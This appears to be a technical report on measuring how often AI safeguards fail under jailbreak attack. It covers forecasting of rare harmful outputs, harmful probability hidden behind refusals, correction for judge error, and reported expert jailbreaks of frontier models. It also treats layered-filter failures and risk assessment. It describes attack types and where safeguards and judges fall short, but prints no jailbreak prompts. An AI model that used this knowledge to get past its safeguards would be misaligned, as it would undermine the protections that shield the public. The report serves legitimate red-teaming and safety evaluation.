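| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The fitted tail also gives the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold. A third quantity is the chance that at least one response will be harmful if the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

As with repeated attempts, this chance can be high even if every p is small. Plotting it against n gives a failure curve that measures effort by the number of different queries.

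### Accuracy of the Gumbel-tail forecasts

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had made them. For each substance, they chose one harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would respond to a query with exactly that sentence. They then used the results from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

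They compared the method with a lognormal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Lognormal error |
|---|---|---|
| p for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
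| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the second quantity, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a key word in the sentence because the whole sentence's probability was usually too small to reach any threshold of interest. For the third, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by reusing some of the 100,000 queries.

The Gumbel-tail method did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Its forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with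 72% for the lognormal method, so it is less likely to give a developer false reassurance.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of the probability of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each query and counting how many contained the key word. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 powers of ten, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether that query would have a p above 50% in 75% of cases. This test left out the very small probabilities that make the main task difficult, because 500 responses are too few to measure a p of one in a million.

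The forecasts can also help a red team choose an attacker model. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would turn up a riskier query. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same one. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

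The forecast assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. The line may bend if something limits p. For example, if no query gets a harmful response more than 30% of the time, the scores have a maximum, and extending the line past it makes the forecast too high. The slope is also estimated from only ten queries, so a different sample may give a different slope.

A more dangerous failure occurs when a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test with 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including it, so the fitted line will almost always describe only the other queries. Among 90,000 queries, there is an 83% chance that somebody uses the trick. The lognormal method has the same weakness, and it also uses ordinary queries to determine the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that queries come from the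 same source during the test and after release, but note that attackers may break this assumption by adapting to the model.

### Harmful outputs behind a refusal

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also calculate the probability of harmful output, but for all the likely responses to a prompt instead of one chosen sentence. They build a tree of possible responses. At each step they keep the most probable next token, and also the second most probable if the first has less than 99% of the probability. They stop after eight tokens, so the tree has at most 256 (2^8) branches. A language model then judges whether each branch is harmful, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

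They extend this to an attacker who tries different prompts. If H(x) is the total harmful probability for prompt x, the generative attack susceptibility after q queries is the highest value so far:

GAS(q) = largest H(x) among the original prompt and the q prompts tried

Kapoor and colleagues measured it for four small open models on 100 harmful requests, first without an attack and then with 18 jailbreak templates. All four models refused every request when they always chose the most probable next token. The last column covers 30 of the requests. For these, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each template and counted a request as broken if any response was harmful.

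| Model | GAS(0) | GAS(18) | Requests broken by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

The harmful probability behind Mistral's refusals was about 50 times that of the Qwen models and 100 times that of Llama, although a tester who looked only at the refusals would have considered the models equally safe. Harmful probability also predicted which attacks would work. Its rank correlation with the sampled success rate was between 0.53 and 0.73 across combinations of request and template. For each request, the template with the highest harmful probability succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as a template chosen at random.

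GAS(q) is the chance that one response to the best prompt found within an attack budget of q is harmful. It never falls as the budget grows, but it is not the probability that the attacker has succeeded by then. An attacker who tries 18 prompts, each with a 10% chance of a harmful response, has a GAS of 10% but an 85% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. This is one reason sampling broke most requests on Llama even though its GAS(18) was only 0.144.

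The tree keeps only the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps and omits all other continuations. If those two tokens cover at least 99% of the probability at every step, the tree includes at least 0.99^8, or 92%, of the total probability. If they cover only 90%, it includes 43%. Kapoor and colleagues treat the rest as unknown, so the harmful probability they report could be far too low. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will often begin with a token outside the top two and never appear in the tree. The method is therefore better at revealing weak refusals than at estimating very rare failures.

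Eight tokens are also only the opening words of a response, so the judge has to predict whether the rest would be harmful. That prediction can be wrong, because a model may sound willing and then give nothing useful, or begin with a refusal and then answer. Longer trees would reduce this problem, but their size can double with each added token.

Both probability methods work best for the model's developer or for testers of open models, because outside users of commercial systems often can't see token probabilities. Those users can still estimate p by sampling, but this takes many more queries. Token probabilities also describe only the model. If a separate filter checks the output, the probability that a harmful response reaches the attacker is the probability that the model produces one multiplied by the share of such responses that the filter misses. The filter may miss more of the least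 likely responses, for instance because they are in an unusual format, so a miss rate measured on ordinary harmful responses may not apply to them.

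## Errors that more test runs do not remove

More runs of the same test make its result more precise, but not necessarily more accurate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses will do so whether the test has a thousand responses or a million. More runs also can't show how the safeguard handles attacks or requests that the test left out, or how it performs after the developer changes it. These errors belong in bU, the uncertainty about the median capacity, and each needs its own remedy.

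### Correcting for judge error

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it lets pass. If θ is the true share of harmful responses, the judge flags

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

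Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

If a judge with 98% specificity and 90% sensitivity flags 3% of responses, the corrected rate of harmful responses is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 11 would be harmful, and the judge would flag about 10 of them along with 20 harmless ones, so two-thirds of the recorded failures would be false alarms.

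The formula applies to single responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that over 50 attempts per request, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken. A tester correcting ASR@50 must therefore use a specificity of 60.5% instead of 99%.

### Uncertainty about the judge

Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the judge with human labels. Suppose people label 200 responses harmless and 100 harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 4 of the harmless responses and misses 10 of the harmful ones. Its specificity is then 98% and its sensitivity 90%, as in the example. The table shows how much each source of error contributes to the standard error of the corrected 1.1%, in percentage points.

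| Responses tested | Test sample | Specificity | Sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

Even with 100,000 responses, the standard error is about as large as the estimate. People would have to label about 6,200 harmless responses to reduce the contribution of uncertainty about specificity to the standard error to 0.2 percentage points. This uncertainty matters mainly when failures are rare. At an observed rate of 50%, the same uncertainty would add only 0.5 points to the standard error of a corrected rate of 55%.

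The corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is below the judge's estimated false-alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, got negative values for three of its four corrected film rates, using a specificity estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. But with only 94 labels, the true specificity could be over 99%, in which case an observed rate of 2% could mean a true rate of about 1.5%. A corrected rate of zero should therefore be reported with an upper bound.

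A tester can use simulation to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, resamples the test data in clusters and applies the correction, repeating these steps 10,000 times. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the error rates from Beta distributions, so that a judge with no misses in a small sample isn't treated as perfect. Its corrected interval included zero, and the paper concluded that the result could not support a headline claim. It also counted how many labels would have to change to erase each difference it found, and for one difference, seven out of 600 were enough.

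When failures are rare, it often takes less work to have people read every flagged response. In the example, they would read 30 responses and confirm about 10. Dividing the confirmed rate by the judge's sensitivity again gives 1.1%, but the standard error falls from 1.27 to about 0.35 percentage points because the estimate no longer depends on specificity. The tester still needs a separate sample of harmful responses to estimate how many the judge misses, and the human readers must be reliable.

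### Measured accuracy of jailbreak judges

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses, 45% of which were harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were general language models given written instructions. The specificities below are calculated from Gao's figures. The last two columns apply the same error rates to a test in which 1% of responses are harmful, and show how much the correction magnifies chance error in the observed rate.

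| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate if 1% are harmful | Chance error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 84.0% | 16.8% | 1.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 87.4% | 13.1% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 99.4% | 0.7% | 19 |

The multiplier is 1/(sensitivity + specificity − 1). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the result that the variance grows with the square of this multiplier, and warns against applying the correction indiscriminately. At a true rate of 1%, Qwen2.5-7B seems accurate only because the effects of its high miss rate and low false-alarm rate happen to cancel.

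Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the attack success rate by the classifier's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. Precision was 83.5% in this dataset, but it falls when harmful responses are rarer. If the true rate were 1%, multiplying the observed 16.8% by 0.835 would still give 14%.

Specificity can change too. A well-protected model may answer mostly with plain refusals, which are probably easier to classify than the harmless responses in Gao's dataset, but an attack may produce garbled text that is harder to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than guessing. The paper reports their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

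People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, so this isn't the judges' accuracy on all responses. People considered 1,437 of these 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% for the harmful group, which contradicts its own counts.) The sample therefore contains many responses that are likely to fool judges, and it can't show how many harmful responses the flagging judge missed.

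The study shows that a judge's errors depend on the attack and the model. In one comparison, the attack that makes many small random edits had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correcting for the judge's errors, because it gave the judge so many chances to raise a false alarm. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

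Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They also found that keeping only the 41 requests that judges classified most accurately raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. The smaller set gives more reliable labels but may leave out subtle kinds of harm that matter to the developer. Having people label a sample of responses for each combination of attack and model keeps the full set of requests but takes more work.

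### Attackers who learn between attempts

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that every attempt on a request has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from the responses can raise that chance with each attempt. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds on 0.1% of attempts. A learning attacker also starts at 0.1%, but each failure raises the chance on the next attempt by a tenth of its current value. After 10 attempts, the fixed attack has a 1.0% chance of having succeeded, and the learning attacker has a 1.6% chance. After 50, the chances are 4.9% and 70%.

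A test with ten attempts per request could hardly tell the two apart. The Beta model would make the forecast worse because it lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn from one request on others. Once an attacker has found a general weakness, the safeguard may fail on many requests that seemed to need separate attacks, with almost no extra effort. Testing a thousand more requests with fixed prompts would not reveal this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that attacks adapted to particular defences broke most of the published defences it examined, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

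To measure the risk that a safeguard fails under attack, testers need attackers who can study its responses and change their methods. Testers should also record how much effort each campaign takes to reach its first success.

### Expert campaigns and automated tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, which took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop. It drew prohibited content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic use, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

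*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the US think tank CNAS, describes a similar result for Claude Fable 5. It cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that the institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to agentic use within days. The article doesn't describe this jailbreak as universal.

FAR.AI's automated test found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in 1,500 attacks. This is compatible with the institute's result because FAR.AI measured how often fixed combinations of known techniques succeed across a domain, while the institute measured how long skilled people need when they can adapt. FAR.AI's test could not include a technique missing from its building blocks, however many combinations it ran. The safeguards may also have differed between the tests, since Anthropic planned to refine them after launch.

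Human testing can also produce a clean record. CNAS reports that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards. In February, the institute developed an automated method that improves attacks using only the system's responses. CNAS says this method made jailbreaks easier to find, but OpenAI's card doesn't identify the method behind the six-hour result.

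HEAL Security reports Anthropic's claim that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find, produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. If every tester had the same constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. An eight-hour campaign would then have at most a 2.4% chance of finding one. The institute needed only hours for its jailbreak, although that jailbreak may not have met the bug bounty's definition of universal. The most likely explanation for this gap is that testers differ greatly in skill, methods and access.

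One expert success doesn't determine a failure curve. If log capacities vary between teams with a dispersion of 1.0, a single success after six hours gives a 95% interval for the median of about 50 minutes to 43 hours. One observation also can't show whether 1.0 is right. But the six-hour success is strong evidence against a claim that experts would almost certainly need more than 100 hours.

### Selection of requests and testers

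Testers often choose requests for convenience or because earlier models failed on them. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of requests can change the measured failure rate. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about harassment, 17.8% of responses broke the company's rules. From a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of all conversation turns would potentially break the harassment policy, about 300 times lower. Neither figure measures how often the model fails when people deliberately seek prohibited help.

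If testers know what share of real requests belongs to each type, they can weight the test results to match. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of simple requests and 20% of technical ones. A test with nine simple requests for every technical one gives a failure rate of 2.9%, but the rate for attackers who make only technical requests is 20%. Weighting can't correct for a type of request that the test left out.

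The choice of attacks introduces a similar error. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One attack, which hides the request inside a harmless-looking task, never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max but succeeded on 79.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a tester had dropped this attack after the Qwen result, the highest success rate they found on Claude with the other attacks would have been 42.5%.

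People also disagree about which results count as failures. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. CNAS describes a dispute over another reported weakness, which led the US government to restrict foreign access to the model. CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks by the range of requests they work on, whether they work in agentic use, how dangerous the output is and how many people could reproduce them. If testers set thresholds for these ratings before an attack, they are less likely to disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded.

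### Changes after testing

OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute broke them in six hours. The institute could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and nobody can calculate from it how long the released version would have lasted.

OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. This shows that the repairs worked against known attacks. It is much weaker evidence that they would work against new ones, because OpenAI may have fitted the repairs closely to the known attacks.

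Later versions can also become weaker. Anthropic made the filters on Claude Fable 5 cautious at launch and expected to make them block fewer harmless requests later. That change may let more harmful requests through unless the filters also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions on the company's own website improved the results, so the same model can have different failure curves in different products.

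Testers can detect some of these changes by running the same attacks on every version. They also need new attacks, since a developer can block the old ones without fixing the underlying weakness. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, had human testers try varied approaches, and continued testing after release. A failure curve should include the date and version of the system it describes, and developers should treat it as provisional after any major change.

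### Estimating the remaining uncertainty

A tester can estimate the effect of untried attacks by leaving out one family of known attacks, predicting its success rate from the others and comparing the prediction with the measured rate. Xu and colleagues' data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allow a rough trial of this method, with each of the 13 attacks treated as its own family. The attacks' success rates ranged from 1% to 79.5%.

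On a lognormal curve, the failure probability is Φ(z), with z = ln(a/A)/bR. If all the attacks had the same effort a and dispersion bR, z would vary only with the median capacity A. The z-values for the 13 success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.85. With bR = 1.0, differences between families would therefore contribute about 0.85 to bU for an unknown family.

On an open Llama model, the attacks' average token use ranged from about 900 to 444,000 per request, so the 0.85 reflects both the method and the effort. A proper trial would compare families using the same number of tokens per request.

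The prediction method can also underestimate the strongest attack. If that attack is left out and the z-values are assumed to follow a bell curve, the other 12 attacks give a 95% prediction interval of 0.4% to 69% for its success rate. The actual rate was 79.5%. When each of the other attacks is left out in turn, the interval contains its actual success rate. One miss in 13 is not enough to reject the method, but a well-informed attacker would choose the attack it missed.

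Using several independent teams can show how much the result depends on who does the testing. Suppose three teams need 6, 20 and 90 hours to break the same version. The geometric mean is 22 hours, but the 95% interval for the median team runs from about 46 minutes to 640 hours. With ten teams and the same spread, the interval would be about 8 to 58 hours. The teams should not share methods during the test, and the organiser should report teams that found nothing as censored observations. Even with these precautions, teams that have read the same papers may all miss the same weakness.

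Expert judgement can cover methods that no team has tried. Specialists separately give a median and a range for the capacity, explain their reasons and answer similar questions whose answers are known, so that the organiser can see whether their ranges are usually too narrow. If a specialist gives a 90% range of $25 to $400 around a median of $100, a lognormal distribution implies

bU = ln(400/25)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.84

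Suppose the small number of tests contributes 0.25 to bU, judge error 0.20 and untried families 0.85. If these contributions are independent, bU is √(0.25² + 0.20² + 0.85²), or about 0.91. For a hypothetical safeguard with a median capacity of $100 and bR = 1.0, the 95% confidence curve at $20 is about 45%, compared with 22% when bU was 0.5. The HCLPF, the budget at which the tester is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 5%, is about $4.30. Unlimited tests of the same kind would raise it only to $4.60, because they would remove just the 0.25 that comes from having few tests.

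A discovery that makes attacks much cheaper doesn't fit the bell curve behind bU, so a tester can treat it as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that attackers will find a method that lowers the median capacity from $100 to $1. With bU back at 0.5, the average probability of failure at $20 rises from 7.5% to 26%. If the chance of discovery is 5%, it rises to 12%. Publishing both figures shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed chance of discovery.

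### The objection that this is guesswork

A critic may object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. No data supports the 20% chance of a discovery, so a developer who wants to release a model could choose 1% and an opponent of the release could choose 50%. AI testers also have no generic dispersions, like those nuclear engineers use, to check such figures against.

Leaving this uncertainty out is still a guess, because it assumes that untried attacks add nothing to bU. The expert results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 make that assumption hard to defend. Testers can also check some of the judgements by comparing predictions for held-out families with the results, and experts' estimates with the time the next team needs. If 90% ranges contain the result only half the time, the next ranges should be wider.

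The objection still holds for methods unlike any in the record, since no held-out test can show how often they will appear or how much effort they will take. Testers should therefore publish the measured parts of bU separately from the parts they set by judgement, with reasons for each, so that others can substitute their own values. If a decision to release depends on whether the chance of a discovery is 5% or 20%, the developer should not present that decision as a conclusion from the test data.

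## From the failure curve to risk in deployment

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs more than a failure curve, because the risk also depends on how many people will attack the model and how much effort they will spend. The same safeguard carries far more risk with ten thousand attackers than with ten.

### Adding up the attackers

The expected number of failures is a sum over levels of effort:

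expected failures = n₁F(e₁) + n₂F(e₂) + …

Here n₁ is the number of attackers who spend effort e₁, and F(e₁) is the failure probability at that effort. Nuclear engineers combine a fragility curve with the frequency of earthquakes in the same way.

The probit curve fitted earlier to 200 invented tests was

F(x) = Φ(−2.69 + 0.62 ln x)

where x is the budget in dollars. Suppose that 1,000 people attack the safeguard in a year, each with one harmful request of the kind tested. The last column shows 95% intervals that include only the error from having few tests.

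| Budget | Attackers | Failure probability | Expected successes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 900 | 4.5% | 41 | 15 to 93 |
| $50 | 90 | 40% | 36 | 27 to 45 |
| $500 | 10 | 88% | 9 | 7 to 10 |

About 85 attackers succeed, and nearly half of them spend only $5. An attacker who spends $500 is 19 times as likely to succeed as one who spends $5, but 90 times as many attackers spend $5.

The group that spends the least also contributes most of the uncertainty. The testers saw only one failure in 80 attacks at $1 and $3, so they know little about the lower end of the curve, and any error there applies to 900 people. The logit curve fitted to the same tests gives 86 successes for these 1,000 attackers, almost the same as the probit curve. But if another 100,000 people each spend ten cents on an attack, far below the tested range, the probit curve adds 2 successes and the logit curve adds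 67.

Counting successes treats them all as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Someone who spends $500 may have better skills and a more serious plan than someone who spends $5. Suppose the average success causes $1,000 of damage in the $5 group, $5,000 in the $50 group and $100,000 in the $500 group. The expected damage is then about $1.1 million, of which the ten attackers with the largest budgets cause 80% and the 900 with the smallest cause 4%. A developer worried about petty fraud should therefore test mostly at low effort, while one worried about weapons needs good estimates for determined attackers.

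The expected number can also hide a small chance of a much worse year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone and costs less than $5 to use. If that happened, all 1,000 attackers would succeed. This possibility raises the expected number from 85 to about 131, although in 19 years out of 20 the developer would still see about 85.

### Safeguards in layers

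Developers usually combine several safeguards so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. If each of two layers misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get through both.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling high-risk AI systems, works out what happens when a single cause can disable every layer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Filters may share training data, an underlying model or a definition of harmful content, and a weakness in any of these can affect them all. Let γ be the probability of the common cause, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the miss rates of the two layers when it is absent. If the misses are otherwise independent,

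P(both layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂

The two sides are equal if both layers always fail when the common cause is present.

Suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 5% miss rate comes from a common cause. Then γ is 1%, and each layer misses about 4% of the other attacks. About 1.2% of all attacks get past both layers, nearly five times as many as if the layers were independent. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to 1.0%. Keeping two layers with 5% miss rates but cutting γ from 1% to 0.2% would reduce it to 0.4%.

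Eslamimehr concludes that a developer can't prove a joint miss rate below γ by adding layers. If the developer needs to show a rate of at most 0.5% and γ is 1%, better filters won't help unless they also reduce γ. The true rate may be below γ, because one layer may sometimes keep working when the common cause is present, but the developer can't show that from γ and the layers' separate miss rates.

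Testers can look for a common cause by running every attack against each layer separately. Out of 1,000 attacks, they would expect two or three to pass both layers if the misses were independent, and about twelve with the example's value of γ. But this measures γ only for the attacks they try, and a skilled attacker looks for weaknesses that the layers share. If testers assume nothing about how misses are related, they can conclude only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the best layer's miss rate, which is 5% here.

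Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail at once is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and one in ten if they always fail together. The paper compares seven techniques for preventing AI systems from causing harm of their own accord, and tentatively finds that many of them could fail under the same conditions. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters against misuse. But one of the shared conditions, a developer's unwillingness to accept worse performance in exchange for safety, applies to filters too. For example, a company that loosens its input filter because customers complain about refusals will probably loosen its output filter as well.

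There is also direct evidence that layers can fail together. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) defeated a layered pipeline on 71% of a set of harmful requests on which older attacks had never succeeded.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their hypothetical attackers are novices who need help from an AI assistant over weeks or months. The calculation measures effort in time and has four steps:

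1. Experts use tests of the unprotected model to estimate p_pre(t), the probability that a novice who works on a harmful project for time t succeeds with the model's help. They also estimate Q, the number of harmful requests that the novice makes per day.
2. The red team measures E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards.
3. The developer assumes that the safeguards slow the novice down but change nothing else. Success with the protected model, p_post, therefore comes later by the time spent on evasion: p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).
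4. The developer multiplies the number of attempts per year, a, by the damage per success, D, and by the average of p_post over the times that novices are willing to spend. Subtracting the same product for a world without the assistant gives the harm that the assistant adds.

E(r) is closely related to a failure curve. For example, the probability that E(r) is at most 30 hours is the probability that an attacker who needs r answers gets them within 30 hours.

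Suppose novices make 50 attempts a year. For each attempt, the novice needs 60 answers from the assistant, asks for three a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting all of them. With an unprotected assistant this takes 20 days, and 40% of novices would persist that long, so two attempts a year would succeed. If the safeguards add 40 days and only 8% would persist for 60 days, the number of successes falls to 0.4 a year. Without any assistant, the project might take 100 days and 2% might persist, which gives 0.1 successes a year. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.3 successes a year compared with having no assistant.

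The inputs differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Time to evade the safeguards, E(r) | Red-team measurement |
| Success with the unprotected model, p_pre | Expert estimate from capability tests |
| Requests per day, Q | Expert estimate from capability tests |
| Number of attempts, a | Expert judgement |
| Time that attackers will spend | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement |
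| Success without an AI assistant | Expert judgement |

Red-teamers measure only one of the seven inputs, and that measurement involves some judgement. The main red team keeps its accounts when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time it would take to replace them. A separate team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The developer then has to extrapolate the results to attackers who spend more time than the red team did.

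Even if the red team's results are precise, an error in the other inputs can easily make the risk estimate far too high or too low, and more red-teaming would not reveal it. If 16% of novices in the example would persist for 60 days instead of 8%, the assistant adds 0.7 successes a year, more than twice the first estimate.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, although a developer can make each of them cautious. The model assumes that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards block them. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which would not hold after someone published a universal jailbreak. The researchers simulated that case separately. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, longer than the one month the hypothetical developer allows itself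 to fix the problem or restrict access. This defence depends on harm being slow, and they leave open what to do about attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. They call the whole calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but consider it more helpful than no model.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), its first large-scale use was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study broke a reactor accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities. One of its tools was the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works.

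An event tree for misuse could start with a harmful request and branch on whether the safeguard fails, whether the answer is good enough to use, whether monitoring misses it, and whether the attacker carries out the plan. The failure curve gives the probability for the first branch. If an attacker with $50 to spend has a 40% chance of getting past the safeguard, the answer is usable half the time, monitoring misses 20% of such cases, and a quarter of the remaining attackers carry out the plan, the chance of harm is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier events have happened. An attack that gets past the filter may also be more likely to evade monitoring, so the 20% must apply to attacks that got past the filter.

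Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to do this for AI and found no agreed method. Traditional assessments rely on analysts listing most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a language model than for a reactor. The paper compares two proposals. One is to estimate the risk of specific scenarios, and the other is to use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others, such as earlier stages of a cyberattack. Analysts can update these networks with new test results, but must supply many probabilities that experts find hard to estimate.

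*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more structured way to find the scenarios. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

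Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case can use such an assessment but doesn't replace it. Safety cases generally don't try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates risk, but only for a single route to harm, and it relies on expert opinion that no other route matters.

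### Attackers without a stable frequency

A critic can object that the numbers of attackers in the sum have no stable values to estimate, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to the defenses against them. If the 900 attackers with $5 learn that cheap attacks rarely work and spend $50 instead, the expected number of successes rises from 85 to about 400, even though the safeguard hasn't changed. They may also give up, move to another company's model or wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. Jackson and colleagues raise a related problem with established methods for cybersecurity risk, which assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and can't account for rapid improvements in AI.

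This is a good reason not to present 85 as a forecast. The failure curve is still useful, because "a $50 attack succeeds 40% of the time" describes the safeguard and doesn't depend on how many people will spend $50. For the rest of the calculation, a developer can use scenarios and bounds instead of one frequency. Wisakanto and colleagues choose broad bands because nobody has the historical data to support precise probabilities for new kinds of harm.

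Suppose experts will say only that each group of attackers is between about a third and three times the size assumed above, or 300 to 3,000 people with $5, 30 to 300 with $50 and 3 to 30 with $500. The expected number of successes is then between 28 and 281. If the failure probabilities are also at the low or high ends of their intervals, the range widens to between 16 and 487. This range is narrow enough for a decision if the developer can tolerate 1,000 successes a year, or only 10. If the limit is 100, which falls inside the range, the developer needs better evidence or a stronger safeguard.

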